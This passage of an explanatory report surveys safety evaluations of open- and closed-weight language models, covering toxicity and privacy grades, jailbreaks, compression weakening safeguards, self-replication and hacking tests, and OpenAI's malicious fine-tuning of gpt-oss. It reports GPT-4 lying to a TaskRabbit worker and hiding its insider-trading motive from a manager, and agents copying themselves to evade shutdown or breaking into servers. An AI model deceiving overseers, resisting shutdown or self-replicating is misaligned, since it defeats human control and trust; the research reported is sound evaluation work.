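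How much a model can disclose also depends on its training data. OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so Wang and colleagues had to infer that it included the Enron emails. Researchers can check whether an open-weight model was trained on those emails if its training data is published.

### The same tests on open-weight models

Wang and colleagues ran all eight groups of tests on six open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each. The table shows the grades for toxicity, stereotypes and privacy, where 100 is best. The toxicity grade for each system prompt is an average of the detailed results.

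| Model | Toxicity, ordinary prompt | Toxicity, misleading prompt | Toxicity, overall | Stereotypes | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 79 | 80 | 80 | 98 | 97 |
| MPT-7B | 56 | 25 | 40 | 85 | 79 |
| Falcon-7B | 48 | 30 | 39 | 87 | 70 |
| Vicuna-7B | 46 | 9 | 28 | 81 | 73 |
| Alpaca-7B | 31 | 13 | 22 | 43 | 46 |
| RedPajama-7B-Instruct | 24 | 12 | 18 | 73 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 | 17 | 47 | 87 | 70 |
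| GPT-4 | 76 | 7 | 41 | 77 | 66 |

In ordinary use, the open-weight models differ more from one another than the best of them does from GPT-4. Llama 2 and Alpaca are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's models, yet Llama 2 scores far better. Whether a model's weights are public is a poor guide to how toxic or biased it is, and the developer's training matters more.

Llama 2's large overall lead over GPT-4 on toxicity comes almost entirely from the misleading system prompt. The researchers wrote that prompt for OpenAI's models, so it refers to OpenAI's content policy. They tried 33 hostile system prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that plain demands for swear words worked best. A similar search on Llama 2 might have found a weakness. Users could also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, as Gade and colleagues did with a larger Llama 2 model.

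Frequent refusals probably raised Llama 2's grades too. The benchmark counts a refusal to give personal details as a success, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect privacy grade. MPT, Falcon and RedPajama all scored 100 for fairness, but a model can avoid any gap between groups by making the same prediction about everyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a high fairness grade can indicate a poor predictor.

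Averaging all eight areas would put Llama 2 first with 75, GPT-3.5 second with 72 and GPT-4 third with 69. GPT-4 did best on adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, which measure whether a model answers correctly under difficult conditions. Wang and colleagues also credited it with the best resistance to misleading examples, although their figures put GPT-3.5 slightly ahead, at 81 against 78. An organisation sorting documents might prefer GPT-4, while one running a public chatbot might prefer Llama 2.

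DecodingTrust also used the open-weight models Alpaca and two versions of Vicuna to find small changes of wording that caused mistakes, then tried the same changes on the closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a task that involved comparing pairs of questions, one attack method developed on Alpaca succeeded against GPT-4 89 per cent of the time.

### What compression does to a model's safeguards

Compressing a model to fit a home computer can weaken its safeguards as well as its ability. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied a modified version of the DecodingTrust benchmark to three open-weight models with 13 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna. They pruned half the weights from some copies and used GPTQ or AWQ to quantise others from the usual 16 bits per weight to 8, 4 or 3. They tested the 3-bit and 4-bit settings mainly on the chat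 version of Llama 2.

| Compression | Effect on the grades |
|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | Losses of less than 3 points |
| 4 bits per weight | Losses of less than 5 points |
| 3 bits per weight, AWQ | Losses of up to about 10 points |
| 3 bits per weight, GPTQ | Losses of up to about 50 points |
| Half the weights removed | Losses of more than 5 points in at least three areas |

The 50-point loss was in toxicity. The model compressed to 3 bits with GPTQ answered about 80 per cent of the toxicity prompts, while less compressed versions answered between 10 and 60 per cent. It also did not follow the instruction in its system prompt to avoid toxic content. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only about 8 points, so someone who checked just that score could easily miss the change.

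Hong and colleagues warned that an attacker could compress a model on purpose to break its safeguards. Attackers can already break them for little money by fine-tuning, so accidental damage from compression may matter more. A hobbyist who compresses a model to fit on a small graphics card could weaken its safeguards without knowing it.

Some grades improved after compression. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the chat model's grade for moral judgement from 54 to 76, partly because the model refused fewer questions, but the improvement disappeared at 3 bits. The grades also depended on chance, because these methods adjust the weights using a random sample of text. At 3 bits, changing the sample made the grades vary by as much as 15 points.

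*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) compares small models made by compressing larger ones with small models trained from scratch. Qwen2.5-1.5B, compressed to 4 bits, scored about 63 per cent for trustworthiness, against about 50 per cent for models that were small from the start. Hong and colleagues found more mixed results. Compressed 13-billion-weight models usually kept the strengths of the originals, but models trained with 7 billion weights beat their larger counterparts by more than 5 points in three or four areas. An average score can hide such differences. Benchmarks also define trustworthiness differently. *LLMCBench* (2024) limits the term to robustness and truthfulness, so a toxic model could still score well on it.

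### Where open and closed models differ

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the open-weight models Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna and ChatGLM. The comparison, made in September 2023, used 667 prompts that a responsible model should decline. An automatic classifier sorted the answers into six kinds, from outright refusal to full compliance.

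The models declined requests in different ways depending on the subject. They mostly refused or argued with requests for malicious help or hateful text. When asked for private or sensitive information, they usually said they did not know. GPT-4 refused 21 per cent of these requests and claimed not to know the answer to 77 per cent. Jailbreaks also worked best on these requests.

Harandizadeh and colleagues asked whether models would answer if they had access to the information. This matters for open-weight models because a user can connect a downloaded model to a database of personal records or fine-tune it on one. A model that declined only because it lacked the information might then provide it, even if its refusal training were unchanged.

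Comparisons of open and closed models do not produce a consistent ranking. In 2023, an open-weight model had the best grades for toxicity, stereotypes and privacy. In SecureBio's 2026 test of dangerous biology questions, the models that refused most often were all closed. These results are compatible because a developer can train a model to avoid insults without training it to refuse questions about pathogens. Neither ranking can therefore replace the other, and a single "safety score" combining them would depend mostly on how each subject was weighted.

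### One name, several versions

Even an accurate comparison can soon go out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks. These included 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, with and without a popular jailbreak that asked them to play an amoral chatbot in a story.

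| Test | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive questions answered | 2% | 8% | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 100% | 96% | 78% | 31% |
| Programs that worked as written | 22% | 2% | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that worked after removal of extra text | 46% | 48% | 52% | 70% |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak in three months, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. GPT-3.5 answered six more of the plain sensitive questions, which could be chance. GPT-4 also expressed opinions less often, answering 22 per cent of 1,506 survey questions in June compared with 98 per cent in March. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27 per cent of its answers changed. Asking the same version twice changed only 3 to 7 per cent of answers, so chance explains little of that shift.

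The programming results show that a score can change without a matching change in ability. The June version of GPT-4 wrote better programs, but it put formatting marks around them that stopped them from running. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Its success rate on one formatting task fell from 99.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, mainly because it had started capitalising the answer, which it still put in brackets as asked.

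If GPT-4 was easy to mislead in March because it followed instructions closely, following them less closely may have helped it resist jailbreaks in June. OpenAI may also have strengthened the model's refusals, as Chen and colleagues guessed. In either case, the *DecodingTrust* results for gpt-4-0314 under hostile instructions may not apply even to gpt-4-0613, the snapshot that Harandizadeh and colleagues used.

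Such changes have continued. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API name that OpenAI could point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument* also notes that none of the earlier studies of such drift reports the smallest change it could have detected, so a finding of no change may only mean that the test was not sensitive enough.

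### Testing the copy people use

Downloaded model weights do not change unless someone alters them, so anyone can still check the 2023 grades of Llama 2 7B Chat. But people do make altered copies of open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues found thousands that had been fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Some copies keep the original name with a short addition, and a hosting company may add its own filters or system prompt. Anyone testing an open-weight model therefore has to identify the exact copy, how it was compressed and what instructions it received.

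Hong and colleagues demonstrated that the method of *DecodingTrust* carries over well to open-weight models. But Wang and colleagues, who published their prompts, acknowledged that developers could train models to pass the test, so they planned to keep newer prompts private. Perspective API is an online service that could also change, so researchers comparing old and new models should score both sets of answers at the same time.

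The scores do not transfer, because each was measured on one version of a model under particular system prompts. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) describes *DecodingTrust* and a later benchmark, TrustLLM, as snapshots in time. GPT-4's near-total failure under hostile instructions is a good reason to test other models with such instructions, but Llama 2's results show that another model may respond differently. A hospital that plans to run a 4-bit copy of an open-weight model would learn more from testing that copy with its own system prompt than from any published grade for the original.

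## Tests of autonomous replication and deception

A model might also escape the control of the people who run it and cause harm that nobody intended. Researchers have tested whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there, and whether it would deceive the people supervising it. Replication depends mainly on ability, while deception also depends on what a model tends to do when it could act otherwise, which can differ between equally able models.

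### The test of early GPT-4

Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI gave access to the model to ARC Evals, then a team at the Alignment Research Center and now the independent organisation METR. ARC Evals wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously. Specifically, the team asked whether a program running on a rented cloud computer, with a little money and an account with a language-model API, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

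The team put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The test tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible plans, hiding its traces and hiring people online. GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and OpenAI concluded that it was probably not yet capable of replicating on its own.

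ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which accepted longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that the team would need both fine-tuning and the released version before anyone could reliably judge the launched model. GPT-4's weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, so any copy of the program would have had to keep calling OpenAI's service.

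### The CAPTCHA episode

During the test, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 lied and said it had a vision impairment. The story drew more attention than ARC Evals had expected.

The log in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that GPT-4 had a good deal of human help. The prompt stated that GPT-4 could not solve CAPTCHAs and told it to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher carried out GPT-4's commands and described the web pages in text. The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to delegate it to a copy of itself,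 which would have been no better at solving it. A researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

Nobody had suggested that GPT-4 lie, although the false name may have implied that it was supposed to pass for a person. In the reasoning it wrote before replying, GPT-4 stated that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The worker sent the solution, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip. The puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 returned to the login page, so it never got into the account.

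The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a plausible lie that suited its task, but a single run cannot show how often it would do so. The run is also poor evidence that GPT-4 could act alone, because it had help. ARC Evals allowed that help on purpose, to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time.

### Twelve tasks for four agents

The team's follow-up, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to unfamiliar problems. This time, the researchers did not help agents that got stuck. They intervened only to override refusals, so the scores roughly indicate what the models could do without safeguards.

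The agents completed only the easiest of the 12 tasks and made some progress on harder ones. At least one agent succeeded at four tasks. The launched version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version, which suggests that the first test somewhat underestimated the model OpenAI released.

Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users who could not fine-tune these models would get them close to autonomous replication. But they found that prompts and the surrounding software made a large difference, and they expected fine-tuning to produce much more competent agents, even if it was done for another purpose. They warned that their tests could not rule out autonomous replication by the next generation of models.

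### GPT-4 as a stock trader

Scheurer and colleagues tested for deception in a repeatable setting, with GPT-4 acting as an automated stock trader at a simulated firm under pressure to improve its results. GPT-4 received an inside tip about a lucrative trade and enough information to know that management disapproved of insider trading. In most runs, it made the trade anyway. When it reported to its manager, it consistently hid its real reason for the trade, although nobody had instructed it to deceive.

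Because the firm was simulated, Scheurer and colleagues could change one detail at a time, such as the pressure on the model, the apparent risk of getting caught or the initial instructions. Misconduct became less common when they reduced the pressure or told GPT-4 not to break the law. The results therefore show that GPT-4 could behave this way under certain conditions, but not how often it would do so in a real firm with different instructions.

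Later experiments have found similar behaviour in other models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for strategic deception "weakly plausible", meaning that it supports a concern but has serious limitations. It was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or reproducing familiar patterns of text in response to artificial prompts. The review also probably included too many striking results, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence.

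### Open models that copied themselves

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models could already replicate themselves. They told Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B each to create a running copy of itself on the same device, and counted a trial as a success if a separate, working copy existed at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. Neither model ever refused. In one failed trial, the agent suspected a technical conflict and shut down the process its own model was running on.

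*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the group's work to 32 models. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded seven times each, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a decent home computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher general test scores tended to do better. Ten trials are too few to conclude that the other 21 models can't self-replicate, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten trials in about 6 per cent of cases.

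The setting was easy. The target was another container, a sealed-off software environment, on the same machine. In the 2025 experiments, the models had to log in to obtain this container, but the prompt included the passkey. The folder they had to copy contained ready-made scripts for starting the model. The task still took some problem-solving, because Pan and colleagues deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. But the models did not have to earn money, break into anything or avoid anyone trying to stop them.

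Pan and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Google had reported much weaker results for more capable models, and argued that the companies had done too little to draw out their models' abilities. They may be right, but the companies had also set different tasks, such as OpenAI's involving a Bitcoin wallet and Google's involving its commercial cloud platform. The Fudan results show that open-weight models of 2024 could install and start themselves on a computer they were allowed to use, which is only part of what ARC Evals had meant by replication.

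In 2024, Pan and colleagues also showed that an agent could survive a shutdown by copying itself first, but only after they had added code instructing it to replicate when someone tried to stop it. In 2025, they described runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These runs are closer to evidence that agents tend to copy themselves to avoid shutdown, but the researchers had designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour.

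The UK's AI Security Institute took a more piecemeal approach in 2025 with RepliBench, a benchmark that divides replication into obtaining resources, getting weights out of a secure system, installing them on a new computer and staying there. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of independent attempts would meet it. The benchmark also scores each skill separately, so a good result does not mean the model could carry out the whole sequence.

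Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", a weaker rating than they gave deception, because the Fudan study and RepliBench had conflicting results. Their review covered nothing from 2026.

### Breaking in first

One of the main shortcuts in earlier studies was to give the model access to the target computer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) instead required the model to break in, copy a language model onto the computer and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

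Four of the tested models were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other six were closed and could not access their own weights, so they had to copy Qwen's instead. The closed models' scores therefore measure the skills needed for replication, although none of these models replicated itself.

| Model | Weights | Runs refused | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
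| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 1 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 0 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 0 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 4 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 42 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
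| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues left refusals out of their main figures, which makes sense for open-weight models because a user can remove a model's tendency to refuse. The last column is closer to what someone would get from the models as released.

Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and better than every other closed model in the table except Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 had only 48 and 36 runs that did not end in a refusal, so the true difference between them could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. The comparison is also uneven because the open models could pass the copying stage to a second agent with a fresh memory, while the closed models did everything in one session.

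Breaking in was often easier than the steps that followed. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, but in many of those runs the second agent never found the files it had to copy. The targets were weak, each with one simple flaw and no defences, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these models would do against a well-maintained server.

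Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first target, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If those rates held for a single unbroken chain, it would get through all three targets about one time in 1,000. Yet the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain across rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the initial prompt. Air and colleagues then ended the experiment.

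A chain of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would need to attack more than three equally vulnerable machines with enough memory to run the model. In this experiment, each machine had a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few poorly protected web servers have.

### How the 2023 result has aged

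ARC Evals' null result on autonomous replication was accurate for early GPT-4 with the tools the team had built by then. It fails two of the conditions for transfer to current open-weight models, because nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4 to elicit its abilities and the current models are far more capable. One of the tasks in 2023 was to install a language model on a new server. Three years later, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters could break into a server and then install a language model on it in about one in three attempts.

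Much of the change is due to models' ability to carry out longer tasks. METR estimates the length of programming task, measured by the time a human would need, that a model can complete about half the time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's figure was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4, compared with 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that starts to fail after a few minutes cannot rent a computer, install a model and check that the copy works, even if it could do each step separately.

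All of these models are closed, and their figures may not apply directly to open ones. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, so it might be able to complete tasks of a few hours. But open models have tended to do worse on long tasks than their general scores suggest, as Llama 3.1-405B and GLM-5.2 did in the hacking tests.

### Why deception must be tested model by model

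Findings about deception transfer less predictably. An open-weight model as capable as GPT-4 could probably tell the same lie to a TaskRabbit worker, because the lie took little skill. Whether it would lie without being told to depends on how its developer trained it. GPT-4's behaviour in the trading simulation does not predict how an open-weight model would behave, but it is a good reason to run the same simulation on one.

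In Air and colleagues' experiment, the tendency to refuse varied widely even among one company's models. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time, while Qwen3.6-35B never refused. The mix of prompts may explain part of this difference, but ability does not, since Qwen3.6-35B could complete the task.

These findings matter little to someone who wants a deceptive model, because they can instruct or fine-tune an open-weight model to lie. The trading simulation is more relevant to a company that downloads a model and relies on it to report honestly. As with toxicity, that company would have to test its own copy.

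### Whether open release makes loss of control worse

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) exclude loss of control from their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The studies described here give that position some support. In nearly all the replication tests, a person told the model to copy itself, so the results show what models can do when asked. Some of the most serious incidents have also involved closed models. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a test environment.

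The opposing argument is mostly about how hard a model is to stop after something goes wrong. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models for their first experiment because a copy of an agent built on a closed model still depends on the developer's server. If OpenAI turned off that server, the original and the copy would both stop. A copy of an open-weight model can run on its own, and stopping it means finding every computer it has spread to.

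Open weights also remove a difficult step, since a closed model trying to become independent of its developer would first have to get its weights out of a guarded system. Kinniment and colleagues did not require this for autonomous replication because an agent could keep paying for access to the model, but the developer could still close the agent's account. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent noticed that Qwen's weights were publicly available and downloaded them from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it.

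These arguments give good reason to think that an escape by an open-weight model would be harder to reverse, though they do not show that one is more likely. The risk added by a new release also depends on which models are already available. Nobody can withdraw the Qwen models that replicated in these tests, so another model of the same ability would change little, but a much more capable one could make replication work against better-defended targets.

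The lack of evidence is hard to interpret. Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies closely matched real conditions, and they doubt that researchers could responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Nobody can safely release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see how far it spreads. Closed-model developers may also have less reason to keep testing for autonomous replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the abilities that trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects decisions to release a model.

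## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most of the studies so far tested models roughly as their developers offered them, so they did not show what capabilities someone with the weights could have added. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks relevant to biological weapons, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. It then compared the result with its closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

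### Why train a dangerous model on purpose

Because anyone can retrain a downloaded model, OpenAI argued that developers should find out how dangerous retraining could make a model before they release it. OpenAI criticised the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 for estimating harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The criticism was a little unfair to Meta, which had also run uplift studies, though it had not published a test of a version trained to do harm.

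OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology or hacking, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. "High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

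OpenAI also specified the attacker, as Kapoor and colleagues had asked of every risk analysis. This attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing, but cannot train a model of this quality from scratch. The last assumption depends more on the attacker's limited skill than on limited money. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, also within seven figures, not counting staff, data and failed attempts.

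### From refusals to added skill

OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns a reward. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model's score on a difficult science test held steady. OpenAI therefore seems to have avoided the damage that the Combating Terrorism Center warned about.

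OpenAI then made two specialised versions. It trained one on biology questions and on searching the web for answers. Early experiments had shown that the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI created extra training material for that skill. It trained the other on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI blocked websites that contained the solutions.

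Finally, OpenAI tried to improve the models' performance when running them, for example by taking the most common of several answers or letting a model try again after a failure.

### Biology scores

Four internal tests measured ability in biology. In the first, models wrote long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat that OpenAI's GPT-4 trial had covered. The second used multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge. In the third, ProtocolQA, models had to find the error in a published laboratory procedure. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, used the same task with unpublished procedures that scientists had written down from their own work.

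OpenAI published most of these scores as charts, so the percentages below come from an online summary of its paper. They fit the paper's description except on tacit knowledge, where the paper puts the retrained gpt-oss one percentage point above o3, while the summary and the model card put o3 first.

| Model | Threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
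| gpt-oss-120b before retraining | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b after all biology stages | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 without refusals, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 63 | 54 | 36 |

For the last three tests, the human figure is the score that only the best fifth of experts exceeded. On the tacit knowledge test, choosing the experts' most common answer to each question would have scored 80, higher than any model scored.

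Every model that answered the threat questions scored more than three times the expert estimate, with Qwen3 Thinking highest at 76.8. But a language model marked the answers against detailed rubrics, which may reward long and thorough writing, a problem that also arose in the GPT-4 trial. On both tests of finding practical mistakes, however, all the models, including o3, scored below the experts.

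### How much an ordinary test would have missed

Each figure below is the change in percentage points from one stage of retraining to the next, which shows where the gains came from.

| Test | Removing refusals | Adding browsing | Adding biology training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat questions | +62.5 | +4.4 | +4.6 | +71.5 |
| Tacit knowledge | −1.0 | +8.4 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| ProtocolQA | −4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 | +1.7 |
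| TroubleshootingBench | +0.7 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +2.7 |

gpt-oss would have scored zero on the threat questions if it had been tested only as released, which is how outsiders had to test GPT-4. Removing refusals accounted for almost nine-tenths of the modified model's score and is the easiest step for an attacker to copy. Browsing and biology training together added 9 points.

The other three tests cover ordinary laboratory work, and the model rarely refused their questions. A standard evaluation would have come within 3 points of the final score on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, and within 8 on the tacit knowledge test. Most of those 8 points came from browsing. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser before this experiment, so a user who connected it to a search tool might get some of that gain without further training.

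Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the 4-point fall after OpenAI removed the refusals is about four questions, and the total gain from retraining is about two.

An ordinary test therefore misses much more when its questions sound dangerous. A test with harmless-sounding questions can come close to the worst-case result even if the model still refuses dangerous requests, but it measures dangerous ability only indirectly.

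### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER, on four outside tests. The tests covered work with particular pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, problems in virology laboratories, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. OpenAI found that the retrained gpt-oss scored, on average, about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

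The DeepSeek comparison is not very reliable. To estimate what browsing would add, OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product that it believed was built on DeepSeek R1. According to the model card, this setup introduced some uncertainty. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss only on its internal tests.

SecureBio also set longer tasks, including biological design, and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI, the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model on this wider set but was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers. The rough tie with o3 on the four tests may therefore overstate gpt-oss's ability, since weaknesses that appear in longer tasks can go undetected in short questions.

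### Hacking scores

Retraining improved hacking performance much less. The original gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Practice on easier challenges slightly improved its results on professional-level ones, but the change was within the margin of error. The retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 when a challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts worked.

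OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks of the kind AISI later used. No model completed the attack in any of them unaided. The paper implies some successes when OpenAI supplied hints, but the model card reports none.

Browsing hardly helped either. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4 per cent. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. OpenAI thought extra hacking practice did little because gpt-oss had already had extensive training in long tasks of this kind.

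Better software around the model might have helped more. OpenAI acknowledged that teams of agents, like those the Illinois group built around GPT-4, could do better than its own simple setup. OpenAI's practice material also contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The small gain is good evidence about the training OpenAI tried, but weaker evidence about what a specialist hacking team could build.

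In its hacking tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. It did not run the three other open-weight models, so the results cannot show how much the release added to what attackers could already do with models available for download.

### More attempts at the same task

Taking a vote among several answers did not improve the biology scores. For the hacking tests, OpenAI had the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and separately trained it on successful attempts by an early version of o3. Neither method raised scores by more than 4 points.

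Repeated attempts are harder to dismiss. OpenAI estimated their effect with this formula:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10 per cent chance each time needs 14 attempts to reach a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If α is 0.5, because the model keeps repeating its mistakes, it needs 174.

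OpenAI fitted the formula to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. It thought that well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws on their own machines, but that the number would probably deter anyone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. The figure is an extrapolation, so the true number could be quite different.

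### OpenAI as a stand-in for an attacker

In some ways, OpenAI was a stronger attacker than almost anyone who will download gpt-oss. It had its own training software, the staff who built the model, and biology data prepared with specialists. OpenAI noted that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of that data. The retrained model's scores may therefore overstate what a lone attacker could achieve.

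A state programme or a company might do better than OpenAI, which described its specialist data as fairly small and incomplete. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data and did not test the effect of putting it back. As indirect evidence, it compared gpt-oss with its closed model o4-mini, which was trained on about twice as much biology-related data. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests that restoring the filtered material might not bring quick gains, though OpenAI listed doing so among the methods that could raise the scores.

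METR (2025), which reviewed the method, pointed out another gap. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights. A poorer attacker would then benefit from the start-up's money and skill. OpenAI had left this scenario outside the scope of the review.

Malicious fine-tuning therefore brings a test much closer to the worst case, but the result is still not an upper limit. OpenAI described its hacking scores as probable lower bounds.

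### The comparison with rival open models

OpenAI gave extra weight to marginal risk in this decision because it could not intervene after the release. It concluded that on most biology tests at least one existing open-weight model already came close to the retrained gpt-oss. The scores support this for the threat questions, where two of the existing models scored higher, and for tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 scored about a point lower. But the best existing model scored more than 4 points lower on ProtocolQA and more than 7 points lower on TroubleshootingBench.

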